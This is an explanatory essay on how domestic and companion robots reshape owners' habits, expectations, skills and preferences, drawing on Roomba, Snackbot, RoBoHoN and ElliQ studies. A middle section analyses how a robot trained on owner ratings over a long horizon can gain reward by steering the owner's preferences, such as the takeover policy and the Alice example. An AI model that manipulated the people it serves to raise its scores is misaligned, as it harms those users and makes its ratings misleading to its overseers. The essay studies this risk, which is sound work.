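# Robots that change the habits and expectations of the people they serve

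## Why a robot should not be judged only by the people it has changed

Household robots do physical work or keep people company in private homes and care homes. Robot vacuum cleaners are by far the most common kind. In 2026 a few companies also began sending humanoids, robots with two arms and a roughly human upper body, to clean for paying customers. People adapt to these machines. Roomba owners clear the floor before the vacuum runs, and older people who live with ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion, may start to count on its morning greeting. Makers and care providers are right to ask these people how good the robot is, but a person's answer depends on what she is used to, expects, wants and can still do herself. The robot may have changed all of these by the time she answers.

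In an invented case, Marta is 74, lives alone and does her own laundry, which she half enjoys. She is particular about collars. She leases a robot that washes, hangs up and folds, and in the first month she gives it 4 out of 10 because the shirts come back creased. Within a few weeks she has stopped doing laundry anyway. A year later she gives the robot 8. It folds exactly as it did before, but she has stopped minding about collars, can no longer carry a full basket up the cellar stairs, and was miserable during the week when the robot was away for repair. Her 8 is sincere, but anyone at the company who compares the two scores will wrongly conclude that the product has improved.

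### What changed in Marta's year

Marta no longer irons on Sundays. This is a change of *habit*, something a person does regularly with little deliberation. Taken alone, it is the least worrying change, since she could start again next week and the point of the lease was to get out of doing laundry. However, the robot's hours of use go up when she stops washing by hand, whether or not she is better off, so heavy use shows little more than that she has handed over the chore.

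An *expectation* is what a person believes the robot, the home or other people will or should do, and satisfaction depends partly on whether it is met. Shen and Du (2026), in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, relay complaints from people who tried robot housekeeping services that folding one garment often took more than ten minutes. A customer who expects human speed will rate that poorly, but one who has come to expect laundry to take all day won't, so the score rises although the folding is as slow as ever. Expectations can also make ratings too low. 梁 (2026), in *149元保洁，机器人先被普通家庭上了一课*, argues that films and demonstration videos led the public to expect a robot that copes with a home as a person would from the moment it arrives. Compared with that, an ordinary robot looks worse than it is. An evaluator can easily check for both errors by timing the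 folding and looking at the shirts. Expectations about other people are harder to check. If a customer's son used to come on Sundays and carry the laundry basket, and neither of them now expects him to, inspecting the shirts won't reveal that change.

Ratings are most misleading about skill. The robot's value to Marta is roughly the difference between her life with it and her life without it, which grows when life without it gets worse. So as she loses the strength for the stairs, or forgets which setting shrinks wool, the robot becomes more valuable to her and she rates it higher, even though she has been harmed. This is *dependence*, meaning reliance on the robot that leaves a person worse off or less able when it is absent.

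It would be unfair to blame the robot for all of this. Marta might have become unable to manage the stairs at 75 anyway, so she should be compared with the *no-robot baseline*, which is how her habits, preferences and, in this case, strength would have developed without the machine. Losing a skill also isn't always bad, and few people regret being unable to beat a carpet. Some people have little ability left to lose. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that the people who asked to join a robot trial in Wuhan included a couple, both 75, who already struggled with cooking and cleaning. Heavy reliance on a robot would mean something quite different for them than for Marta.

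That leaves her *preferences*, or how she ranks outcomes, which can differ from what she does and from what she says. A year ago she ranked crisp collars above a free Sunday, and now she doesn't. Her rating accurately reflects her current ranking, but last year she would have called the same shirts a failure. A researcher can log habits, ask about expectations and test skills to help correct her rating of 8. But even a perfect measurement of her preferences would not settle whether the company should go by her current ranking or last year's.

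### Household humanoids in late 2026, and what they learn from

Few people are in Marta's position yet. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, dates the first American consumer service with humanoids to 14 May 2026, when the San Francisco firm Gatsby began charging $150 per apartment. Tau Robotics, also in San Francisco, followed at the end of July, charging selected applicants $30 an hour. A person steers each Tau robot from a central location with help from AI. The company's chief executive, Alex Koch, explained in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid. Koch also thought that many of the first customers had rarely or never had a cleaner. In those homes the robot mostly replaces cleaning the owners did themselves, so it could change their habits and skills.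 Tau's service was still a pilot in early December, usually with two robots per visit, according to Maxam (2026) in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*.

Customers can also buy a humanoid. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month, and Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected it in American homes at the end of 2026. It too depends on people at first, and Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Without such help, humanoids are improving but still unreliable. Hart reports that in September 2026 a robot from the American firm Figure AI succeeded at 56% of its tasks across 30 homes that were new to it, with success rates of 67% for making beds and 40% for tidying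 toys. Humanoids are still rare anywhere. For 2025, the International Federation of Robotics put the number working in industry and professional services at about 7,000, while shipments of robot vacuums ran to tens of millions.

In China, X Square Robot and the services platform 58.com sell a three-hour clean for 149 yuan, for which a human cleaner, a robot and an engineer arrive together. The robot stays off unless the customer agrees to its use. In Wuhan, the company GigaAI unveiled a wheeled humanoid, the SeeLight S1, on 20 May 2026 and announced that 100 ordinary households would get one on free trial from the third quarter. In June, 武 (2026), in *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验*, reported that a first batch of 100 robots was already on test in a residential community, and separately listed the 100 free household places as a plan for families with old people, children or pets. It is unclear whether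 the household trial began. A promotional text of 25 August, 中华网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), describes the S1 as working in the Wuhan community and announces a partnership with a chain of furniture malls, but does not mention the 100 households. By early December, there was still no public confirmation that the trial had started.

So far, these robots learn mainly from their own successes and failures at chores. X Square uses what goes wrong in paying homes to revise its hardware, data collection and model training, according to 梁. GigaAI plans to collect data from the robot's work, with the household's informed consent, to find faults and guide upgrades, and one of its vice-presidents told China Daily that the S1 "keeps learning through daily use". *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026) describes several other firms that gather experience in hotels, laundries and care sites before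 trying private homes. Training a robot on whether it folded a towel gives it little incentive to change its owner, but that incentive appears once the company starts to optimise for the owner's approval.

### Rewards, policies and horizons

A company's *evaluation signals* are the data it uses to judge or train its robot. They can include star ratings, hours of use, and corrections, such as Marta telling the robot that the towels don't go in that drawer. Where customers pay by the month, as some will for NEO, they can also include renewals. The changes in Marta over the year distort all of these signals. Her corrections stop once she no longer minds about collars, so the robot appears to have become more accurate, and she is nearly certain to renew once she can't manage the basket.

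Signals can shape a robot when engineers feed them into a learning algorithm. They can also shape it when managers try two versions of the software in a few hundred homes each and keep the one with more renewals. This comparison can favour the same behaviour even if the robot itself does no learning.

The *reward* is a number that the learning algorithm receives after each step, with higher meaning better. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action. The *horizon* is how many future steps count when it chooses. The algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward over the horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from this standard set-up.

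Suppose, then, that the reward is Marta's weekly rating and that only two policies are available. Under the helper policy the robot carries the basket while she irons, and she gives it 7 every week. Under the takeover policy it does everything, badly by her standards, and she gives it 4 a week for four weeks; after that she has stopped minding about collars and gives it 8. (The numbers are made up.)

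| Horizon | Helper policy | Takeover policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 28 | 16 |
| 16 weeks | 112 | 112 |
| 52 weeks | 364 | 400 |

Changing what Marta wants lowers the robot's score slightly at first and raises it later, so over a long enough horizon the takeover earns the higher total. An *influence incentive* exists when every best policy for a given objective changes the person's preferences, as is the case here at 52 weeks. Training only has to compare the two totals, neither of which falls when Marta loses the use of the stairs. The robot doesn't need instructions to change her or a theory of her mind. A shorter horizon would remove this incentive, but Carroll and colleagues warn that it can create others.

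### Influence and steering

*Influence* is any change in a person's habits, expectations or preferences that would not have happened without the robot. *Steering* is influence that arises because it raises the measure by which the company trains or judges the robot. The two can look the same to Marta. If she gives up ironing because the charging dock stands where the ironing board used to go, that is influence but not steering, because the change had nothing to do with the company's measure. It would be steering if the company had tried several versions of its software and kept the one that gets to the shirts before she does because owners who gave up ironing renewed more often.

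A practical way to tell them apart is to ask whether the robot would behave the same way if her change of heart could not affect its score. The dock would still be in the way, but the race for the shirts would probably never have started.

Steering can happen without anyone intending it, and it isn't inherently bad. A maker could reward an exercise robot for getting its owner to enjoy walking, and an owner who signed up for that would have no complaint. Unsteered influence can also do harm, as when Marta loses her Sundays because of the badly placed dock. The special problem with steering is that when a company selects for high scores, and changing the customer is one way to get them, a rising score is no longer good evidence that the work has improved.

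### Why "never influence anyone" is not available

Any robot that acts in a home changes the people who live there, so it can't follow a rule that it must leave them as it found them. Marta starts looking for her mugs on the lower shelf if the robot puts them there, and she stops asking it to handle her woollens if it refuses to. Deferring to people's habits affects them too. At a technology fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, 龚 saw a robot dog from China Mobile that accepts an instruction to do things according to the owner's old habits and passes it to a language model that controls the rice cooker and other appliances. This is convenient, but it probably also makes an old habit a bit harder to drop.

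Besides, people get robots to be influenced, in the sense defined above. One woman who wrote to the Wuhan company was exhausted from looking after two children and elderly parents. She wanted a robot so that she could spend more time with the children, which meant changing her habits.

The same problem arises in theory. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define what an AI system should optimise for a person whose preferences change. Each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, the only optimal behaviour was to do nothing, which would make a domestic robot useless.

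The narrower questions worth asking are therefore whether a robot should avoid influencing the preferences people will use to judge it, and how it could. An example from the same paper shows why the first is hard. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that it gets more reward for soothing her worries about her health than for nagging her about vegetables. Alice is truly satisfied in the end, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

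People change their minds, often for good reasons. A rule against steering would protect the earlier Alice, but enforcing last year's wishes is a different wrong, *preference lock-in*, which means holding a person to preferences recorded before they changed their mind. Marta may be happier without the ironing, and nobody else knows what her Sundays are like now, so her score of 8 has to count for something. It should count alongside what she said she wanted before the robot arrived and things that a change in her tastes cannot affect, such as the state of the shirts and whether she can still get a basket up the stairs.

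## What to expect when a cleaning robot enters a home

Researchers have studied robot vacuums in homes for about twenty years, and they have better records of how people change around these machines than around any other household robot. A robot vacuum is a simple machine that cleans floors, gets stuck, and goes back to its dock. Even so, owners have cut up rugs and sawn out door thresholds for it.

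*Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, gives the fullest account. The researchers gave a Roomba to each of 30 households that had never owned a robotic appliance. They visited each home before the robot arrived, when the family unpacked it, and again after two weeks, about two months and six months. One household dropped out before the last visit, leaving 149 visits in all. The team's methods paper, *Robots in the Wild*, dates the fieldwork from June 2007 to August 2008. The 48 adults were mostly well educated, and about half of the households earned more than $100,000 a year.

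### Four stages with a Roomba

Before adoption, people expected the robot to work without their help. They vacuumed about once a week and planned to have the robot do it daily. The researchers asked them to draw a plan of the home and mark where the robot would run, and every household marked the entire indoor area. Six people who hadn't known that robot vacuums existed based their expectations on films, and expected abilities such as detecting dirt from a distance. One man said he would rather not use a robot if he had to clear wires off the floor for it. He did have to clear the floor, and he gave up after a few runs.

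*Adoption* is the team's name for the first encounter. Households ran the robot for about 15 minutes and then looked in its bin to see how much dirt it had found. Parents put their own feet in its way to check that it was safe. Two small boys chased it, yelling "It's alive!" The adults rated the robot from 1 to 7 before and after this first run:

| What they rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
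| Intelligent operation | 3.6 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness in cleaning | 4.93 | 5.19 |
| Ease of use | 5.13 | 5.35 |
| Entertainment value | 4.27 | 4.75 |
| Emotional attachment | 3.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall impression | 4.58 | 5 |

All six average ratings rose, but the increases for usefulness and ease of use were small enough to be due to chance. After a quarter of an hour, people found the robot cleverer, more fun and more lovable, but had not clearly changed their minds about how well it cleaned. Although the team asked for ratings again on later visits, their published comparison covers only this first run, so it does not show what people thought after six months.

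*Adaptation* took roughly the next month. Owners ran the robot more than the floors needed, and tried it on the porch and inside a van. It broke a full-length mirror, sucked up toys and damaged furniture. Owners forgave it because they thought it was still learning its way around, though this Roomba could not map a house. The owners adapted instead. They folded up rugs, picked up clutter and blocked the robot's path with toy cars. One put a book under a lamp so that the robot would stop getting stuck on it, and another cut the tassels off a rug.

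People were also most sociable with the robot in these weeks. Thirteen households named it within two weeks, three bought it costumes, and 19 talked to it, though only 12 still did by the sixth month. Part of the early enthusiasm was a *novelty effect*, a temporary rise in interest or approval because the robot is new.

In *routine use* the Roomba went back to being a tool, but it needed more attention than people had planned for. Many owners ran it in one room at a time and rotated the rooms. One household had marked all three floors on its plan, but after six months it was running the robot only in busy areas such as the living room and kitchen. Folding rugs and putting away wires before a run had become a habit. Owners who hid the dock behind a sofa forgot they had a robot, so they looked for discreet places where they would still notice it on the way out. Some kept its cleaning brush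 next to the house keys.

### Who keeps using it

Sung and colleagues describe two households that gave up on the robot. One was the man with the wires, and the other liked how the robot cleaned but lost patience with its breakdowns after five months. *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) reports much more disappointment in a similar study of nine households around Lausanne, all of which had been curious about having a robot. After six months, three households had made the Roomba part of their routine, four used it now and then, and two had stopped. The four occasional users all wanted to keep their robots, though none would have bought one.

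Fink and colleagues published ratings from 15 people over the full six months. The average for usefulness was 4.9 before they had seen the robot, 5.2 after they first tried it and 4.2 at the end. The average for the robot's impact on the household rose from 3.5 to 4.2, then fell to 2.8. Overall impression fell from 5.2 to 4.5, which could be chance with so few people. Family members rated the robot in front of one another, so the exact figures aren't very reliable, but the pattern is plausible. A company that surveys customers in the first two weeks is therefore likely to find its product near its most popular. Fink and colleagues estimated that the novelty wore off after about two months.

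The households that kept using the robot had started with the lowest expectations, averaging 4.5 for overall impression, and those that stopped using it had started with the highest, averaging 5.7. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five homes, but it fits the complaint of the man in Atlanta, which was less about the cleaning than about having to help with it.

People may take to newer robots more easily. *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand* (Vrain, Bieser and Wilson, published online in December 2025) reports on ten households in and around Oxford that tried a Deebot N10 for 30 days. This robot maps rooms, mops, and can be scheduled from a phone app. Afterwards, five households won one in a prize draw, and four of the other five bought the same model. When the researchers followed up 15 to 18 months after the trial, three of the nine owners weren't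 using theirs, because of building work, a house move or a fault. The two Lausanne households that stopped, by contrast, did so because the robot had disappointed them. Only one Oxford household used the scheduling during the trial. Another participant preferred to press the button, shut the door, and carry the robot back to its base afterwards.

### Changes people chose

People mostly want a robot vacuum so they can stop vacuuming, but many then run it far more often than they ever vacuumed. In *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues (2021) interviewed 27 people in 24 Danish households, nearly all of which already owned robot vacuums or lawnmowers. In 23 households the number of vacuuming runs rose sharply, in some to seven or more a week. One man in the Lausanne study, who had needed a monthly phone alert to remember to vacuum, ended up running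 the Roomba every day.

Vrain and colleagues measured how a cleaning robot changed the time households spent cleaning floors, which averaged 52 minutes a week before the trial. During the trial, total cleaning time, including the robot's, rose by 189%, while the time people spent cleaning fell by 45%. The robot worked for roughly two hours a week to save its owners about 24 minutes. This may still be worthwhile, since the owner only has to put up with some noise and pay for electricity, and the floors may well be cleaner. By the follow-up, total cleaning time was 44% above the starting level and people's own time was 31% below it, and floors were cleaned about as often as before the robot came. These later figures are rougher because they rest on what people remembered of a single week.

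Some people used the robot as an excuse to do things they had been putting off. In the Lausanne study, a Danish family finally bought covers for the television cables that had long annoyed the mother. A 71-year-old woman had kept stacks of magazines in her living room for over two years. She cleared them away because the robot kept bumping into them and, she said, "I felt so sorry for the robot." She was pleased with the extra space.

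In one Atlanta home, the Roomba kept the floor clean and free of clutter. The mother told the researchers that she wanted the rest of the house to match, so she took on a major clean. The robot had raised her expectations of her home, which gave her more to do. She seems to have been happy about this, but a company asking her whether the robot saved work would have needed to specify whether it meant work on the floor or in the whole house.

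### Changes the robot's limits forced on people

Danish owners altered their homes and gardens to suit their robots. Indoors, they removed door thresholds, fixed furniture to walls, and bought longer legs for a sofa so the robot could fit under it. Owners of robot lawnmowers sank trampolines into the ground, put up fences to keep the mower out of a lake, and replaced awkward patches of lawn with tiles. One man had designed his house with a robot in mind. A couple who had borrowed a robot vacuum for ten days decided to buy one, and checked flats for thresholds and small corners before signing a new lease.

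Nobody forced the people Schneiders and colleagues interviewed to make this trade-off, and none of them thought it was a bad one. I would not expect them to, since the researchers recruited many of them through Facebook groups for robot owners.

Owners would have had no reason to care about thresholds if the robot could climb them, so a designer should count the sawing and refitting as a drawback of the machine, even if they do it cheerfully.

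The daily adjustments are smaller but continue for as long as people use the robot. One Danish household picked things up around the house every morning before the robot started. A parent of three never ran it while out because a stray toy in a child's room would stop it. Other people left the room or paused the television when it started. Owners also had to empty, unclog and repair the robot. Some liked this work, and one found it far more satisfying than vacuuming because he could see the robot work better afterwards.

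Some people did not rearrange their homes for the robot. In Lausanne, the woman with the magazines confined it to the kitchen because she was afraid it would mark her Persian carpets. Fink and colleagues found that people who lived alone rearranged things more easily than people in shared homes, where everyone had to agree on changes such as moving a carpet. A change that suits one person can bother another, and a survey of only the person who bought the robot won't show that.

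Sung and colleagues expected these demands to shrink as robots learned to map rooms, avoid obstacles and perhaps move them with arms. Although robots can now map rooms, the Oxford households still tidied up before each run. Arms may help more, but humanoids are still unreliable at tidying toys, so people will probably have to pick up the toys themselves for a while.

### Who ends up doing the work

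Early American studies raised hopes that a robot would lead family members to share the cleaning. Forlizzi and DiSalvo (2006), in *Service Robots in the Domestic Environment*, studied 14 households and found that the Roomba made cleaning everyone's concern. Sung and colleagues likewise concluded that men and children did more cleaning after the Roomba arrived. In three of the homes they studied, children aged 9 to 12 became the main operators and used the manual to teach themselves to change the filters. The finding still appears in *Why Automate This?* (2025), a paper on which chores people want robots to do.

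Fink and colleagues concluded that a robot does not profoundly change who cleans. In the Swiss diaries, men accounted for 14% of the sessions with an ordinary vacuum cleaner and 23% of those with the Roomba, but women still ran the robot 67% of the time. Children helped eagerly at first, collecting crumbs and lifting carpets out of the way, and then stopped. In Denmark, one person was in charge of the robot in 17 of the 20 homes with more than one occupant. In two homes, the other partner would text that person to ask them to switch the robot on.

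These results conflict less than they seem to, because Sung and colleagues give examples while Fink and colleagues report proportions. A child can take over a Roomba in a few families without the average family changing much. How the robot was introduced may also have affected the results. Forlizzi and DiSalvo had found that a family's first encounter with the robot affects who feels responsible for it, so Sung and colleagues asked everyone, including children, to be present for the unpacking, which most buyers don't do.

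In the Danish study, Schneiders and colleagues mostly interviewed whoever was responsible for the robot, and 22 of their 27 interviewees were men. Perhaps in some homes one partner took over the floors from the other once cleaning them involved an app. The sample may equally be mostly male because men are more likely to join Facebook groups about lawnmowers. To find out whether people now share a chore or one person has handed it to another, an evaluator has to ask everyone in the home.

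### Changes nobody noticed or counted

Field researchers rely heavily on what people tell them, so they will miss some of the changes that people don't notice. A few of these changes show up when two records differ, as with the Atlanta floor plans. A family that now cleans two rooms might not remember that it once meant to clean three floors.

Preparing the floor for the robot is the clearest example of uncounted work. Vrain and colleagues based the 45% saving on participants' logs of their floor cleaning, and the figure excludes time spent picking up socks and moving chairs beforehand. One participant felt she spent as long as ever on the floors because "I have to tidy up more now". The real saving was therefore smaller than 45%, and she may have saved no time at all.

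Standards of cleanliness can also rise without anyone deciding to raise them. *Inferior, yet Transformative* (2024) compares robot vacuums with three kinds of manual vacuum cleaner, using three-week diaries kept by householders. The robots did worse on seven of nine surfaces, or couldn't clean them at all, yet they appeared to raise standards. Vrain and colleagues cite the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found that washing machines led people to expect cleaner clothes and do laundry more often, which used up the time the machines might have saved. Three weeks is a short time to observe a change in standards, so the evidence for robots is weaker than the evidence for washing machines.

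People may also not resume their old cleaning habits after they stop using the robot. Among the Oxford households that had stopped using it by the follow-up, some had returned to their earlier amount of cleaning, but others cleaned even less than before the trial. They may have got used to doing less, or they may just have had a quiet week, since the researchers asked only about the previous seven days and could easily have missed a monthly big clean. It would be worth finding out which, because a household that still wants clean floors is worse off losing both the robot and the habit than never having had the robot.

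### How much of this was the robot's doing

Nearly all of these researchers compared each home with how it had been before the robot arrived, but not with similar homes that had no robot. Some of the changes might have happened even without one. Children grow old enough to help, and people may clean more when they know a researcher is coming to talk about cleaning. Fink and colleagues suspected that their study had prompted extra vacuuming in its early weeks.

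In a follow-up to the 2006 study, Forlizzi gave six families either a Roomba or a handheld stick vacuum of similar cleaning power and asked them all to keep diaries for a year. NSF's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life* reports that the Roomba changed who cleaned and when, while the stick vacuum changed nobody's routine. Both groups kept diaries and received visits, so attention from researchers probably doesn't explain the difference, but only three families had each machine. Vrain and colleagues also mention a randomised trial by Mizobuchi and Hiroaki, in which people with robot vacuums spent the time they saved on other things, including cooking and more cleaning, and used more energy at home. The trial is stronger evidence that the robot itself changes how people spend their time, though it doesn't show whether families share chores or raise their standards.

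Price also distorts these findings. The Atlanta households got their Roombas free and kept them, and the Swiss households paid nothing either. People will keep a free robot they would never buy, as four of the Swiss households admitted, and they may judge a gift more kindly. Most of the Danish owners had spent their own money, but anyone who had sold a disappointing robot was unlikely to be in the sample. Four Oxford households bought a robot after trying one, which is better evidence of satisfaction than any of the ratings.

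The main limit of this evidence for judging newer robots is that the machines studied did not learn from their users' reactions. The Deebot learned the layout of a flat, but neither it nor the Roomba adjusted its behaviour to win a better rating from the person living there. The robots therefore influenced owners to cut tassels and fit longer sofa legs, but there is no sign that they steered owners towards these changes. A robot that learned from its owners might spare them some of this by noticing which rug causes trouble and going round it. It might also learn that owners who clear the floor give higher ratings, and start behaving in ways that get them to clear it. Nobody has yet run a six-month household study of a vacuum that could do either.

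## What to expect from companion and care robots

A robot vacuum changes a household mainly through what it can't do, but a robot that talks also changes how people treat it and each other, and some of the people it affects never agreed to have it. The best record of these effects comes from an office. In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh sent Snackbot, a wheeled robot about 1.4 metres tall with a light-up mouth, to deliver fruit, cookies and chocolate bars on one floor of a computer science building. *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2012) followed 21 staff and students for two months each. They placed 261 orders in total, and the average participant met the robot nine times, for just over a minute each time.

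Snackbot mostly drove itself, but a hidden operator picked its lines from a script. Participants wondered how much the robot did on its own, but none believed they were talking to a person.

### A snack robot and the people around it

Participants said their excitement about Snackbot wore off after two or three visits. By then the robot was part of their afternoon. One person ran out of a meeting with their boss when they heard it in the corridor, and another sometimes came to campus only because a snack was due. In one quiet hallway, where people had mostly kept to themselves, neighbours began to gather and joke on what they called "Snackbot days".

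Snackbot's users also copied each other's manners. One woman said she had been meaner to the robot until she heard a colleague say a proper goodbye to it. Recordings show that at first she took her snack while it was still talking and told it to go away, but later she chatted with it. Bystanders enforced these manners too. When one participant told the robot that a programmer would probably decide where it took visitors, an officemate complained that the remark had made it feel bad. The participant apologised to the robot on its next visit. If it froze mid-script, people hesitated to take the cookie they had ordered, in case colleagues accused them of stealing.

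Some participants became jealous. In a hallway of five participants, neighbours decided that Snackbot had a crush on one woman because it went to her office first and seemed to talk to her longest. The order of visits was mechanical, and the logs showed that it spoke as many words to her as to anyone else. The neighbours took it as proof of the crush when the robot called her name at the wrong door.

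Lee and colleagues also counted remarks that treated the robot as a companion, such as calling it a friend or saying "us". The rate rose from 0.13 in each person's first four meetings to 0.25 in later ones. They also report that people smiled more over time and took fewer snacks without permission, but the printed averages for both show the opposite, so neither finding is usable.

Five of the 21 participants thought Snackbot's small talk was pointless, and one called the robot "an ATM that dispenses snacks". Everyone knew the robot was recording them, which may have affected their behavior. The researchers also had no similar floor without a robot for comparison, so they can't say how much free snacks alone would have livened up the hallways. The jealousy is easier to attribute to the robot, because it was about whom the robot seemed to prefer.

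Care homes also have corridors and shared rooms, and residents may have more time to notice whom the robot visits first. Lee and colleagues recommend that designers make it clear when a robot has no favourites. Evaluators should also talk to people who don't use the robot, because a satisfaction survey of users would miss the officemates who listened in, defended the robot and made fun of it.

### Personal remarks and small favours

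The same 21 people took part in an experiment on *personalisation*, meaning changes in a robot's behaviour based on a stored model of one individual. *Personalization in HRI*, by Lee, Forlizzi and colleagues, reports that after about four deliveries, the robot began making remarks based on its records to nine of the participants. It might mention how often they had ordered the same snack, say it had missed them when they were out, or apologise for the number of times it had broken down in front of them. The other 12 continued to get small talk about the weather or baseball.

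Near the end, on separate visits, the robot asked everyone to suggest stops for a building tour, do a neck stretch with it, and take a mystery snack instead of the one they had ordered. The researchers scaled each of the three results to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averaged them for each person. The personalised group scored 0.49 and the others −0.45, a large difference. People who heard personal remarks also told the robot more about themselves without being asked, and one gave it a battery as a present. Their unprompted disclosures rose from 0.26 to 0.68 per meeting, against 0.25 in the other group.

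Satisfaction barely differed, at 6.05 out of 7 with personalisation and 6.22 without. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would have concluded that the two versions were equally good and missed that one of them got people to do more of what it asked. That influence could be welcome if a robot is asking someone to stretch, but much less so if it is asking them to renew a subscription.

The experiment was small, and the researchers assigned the two versions of the robot by hallway because neighbours could overhear each other. Differences between the hallways may therefore explain some of the results. The personalised robot also took one or two more turns in each conversation, so people may have warmed to it partly because it talked more. Its memory also embarrassed one participant, when it remarked at the office door that they always ordered peanut butter cups.

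### Five women who kept a robot for 18 months

Many companion robots are meant for people who live alone. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) followed five women in Japan, aged 85 to 90, who lived alone. Three had mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia, and two had a psychosis that began late in life. Each had RoBoHoN, a small talking robot from Sharp, at home for 18 months.

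The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80 and depression on a scale from 0 to 15. Higher scores are worse on both scales.

| Woman | Loneliness before | At 4 months | At 18 months | Depression before | At 18 months | Wanted to keep the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 43 | 48 | 6 | 11 | Yes |
| 2 | 39 | 44 | 35 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 45 | 29 | 33 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 47 | 42 | 45 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
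| 5 | 34 | 22 | 26 | 1 | 0 | No |

Nagata and colleagues concluded that scores on the psychological scales did not improve consistently. All five women were somewhat less lonely at the end than at the start, but three of them saw their loneliness scores fall by four points or less, and the same three scored higher for depression. The starting scores may also have been unusually bad. The women had already had a RoBoHoN for a few months, and the researchers had taken it away for two months before the 18-month period began. If a woman missed it during the break, some of her later improvement may only have come from getting it back.

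Other things were changing in these women's lives too. The first woman's kidney disease was getting worse, and her doctors thought this explained her depression. The fifth was going to day care more often and seeing more of her family. The study also overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic and had no comparison group of similar women without robots.

Whether participants wanted to keep the robot had little to do with their scores. The first woman wanted to keep it even though her depression score almost doubled. The fifth had the second-largest drop in loneliness and the lowest depression score, but she declined to keep it because it kept repeating itself. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but a care provider can't rely on how much a resident likes her robot to judge whether it is helping her.

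The four who wanted to keep the robot weren't necessarily mistaken. The third woman said its morning greeting, with the date and weather, gave her day a rhythm. The fourth said she could forget bad things while talking to it. These are good reasons to want a robot, even if it doesn't change a depression score.

Everyone found RoBoHoN fairly easy to use, with usability scores between 62.5 and 95 out of 100. Yet the women and their relatives complained most about its conversation, which was often slow or off topic. The usability questionnaire mostly measured whether they could operate the robot, and brief exchanges about the weather were easy to manage.

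Two of the women took care of the robot in return. One made it a cushion, and the other kept something cold beside it after it mentioned the heat. The first woman, who had delusions about an imaginary animal that persecuted her, sometimes blamed the animal when the robot stopped talking, though her delusions did not otherwise involve the robot. Designers should consider users like her before treating a dropped connection as a minor fault.

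An early improvement may not last, so a short trial can overstate a robot's benefits. Nagata and colleagues cite a study of Hyodol, a talking doll for older people in South Korea, in which depressive symptoms had fallen after three months but the improvement was no longer evident after six.

### How ElliQ starts a conversation

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp with a tablet next to it. Its maker, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has shipped a few thousand to older Americans since 2023, mostly through charities and public agencies that provide them free. Unlike a smart speaker, it acts without being given a command.

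Saslow (2026), in *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot*, describes how the companion robot ElliQ decides when to speak. The software uses what it observes and has stored about the person's habits to calculate an "availability score" between 0 and 100, which estimates how likely she is to respond. If the score is high, ElliQ talks. If it is a bit lower, the robot may only turn, pulse its light or put something on the screen. The software then ranks a few dozen goals, such as getting her to drink water, move about or call someone, and chooses one. It also picks a memory to open with. For example, it might ask about the stomach ache that kept her awake earlier in the week instead of asking how she slept.

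The availability score predicts whether she will answer, but a lonely or polite person may answer when she would rather be left alone. The goals are supposed to ensure that the conversation benefits her. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this works. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that the software is proprietary and that how it learns from users is unclear. The company also updates the software every three or four weeks, so someone who rates ElliQ in March and again in June is rating two somewhat different robots.

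*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and discusses the code of ethics published by ElliQ's maker. The company's chief executive and its product lead are among the paper's authors. According to the code, users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations, so these should reflect the user's wishes where possible. The company also commits to limiting how often ElliQ approaches a person each day, but doesn't give a number. Berlinger and colleagues add that when a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ has to get the user's agreement before promoting it.

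### What users say has changed

Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has had ElliQ for about four years. It greets him in the morning, asks how he slept and may suggest a workout. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, that it was like having somebody living with him, though he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* reports that Dena Divelbiss, 63, who has early-onset Alzheimer's disease, has exercised more, remembered to take her ten medications and met new people since she got ElliQ in February 2025.

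Jan Worrell, the 85-year-old in Saslow's story, lives alone on the coast of Washington State, more than 100 miles from her closest relative. When firefighters set up her ElliQ robot in 2023, she corrected one of them for calling it "her". By the time a storm later cut the power, she was calling it "she", and she worried most about the robot, which had gone dark and slumped forward.

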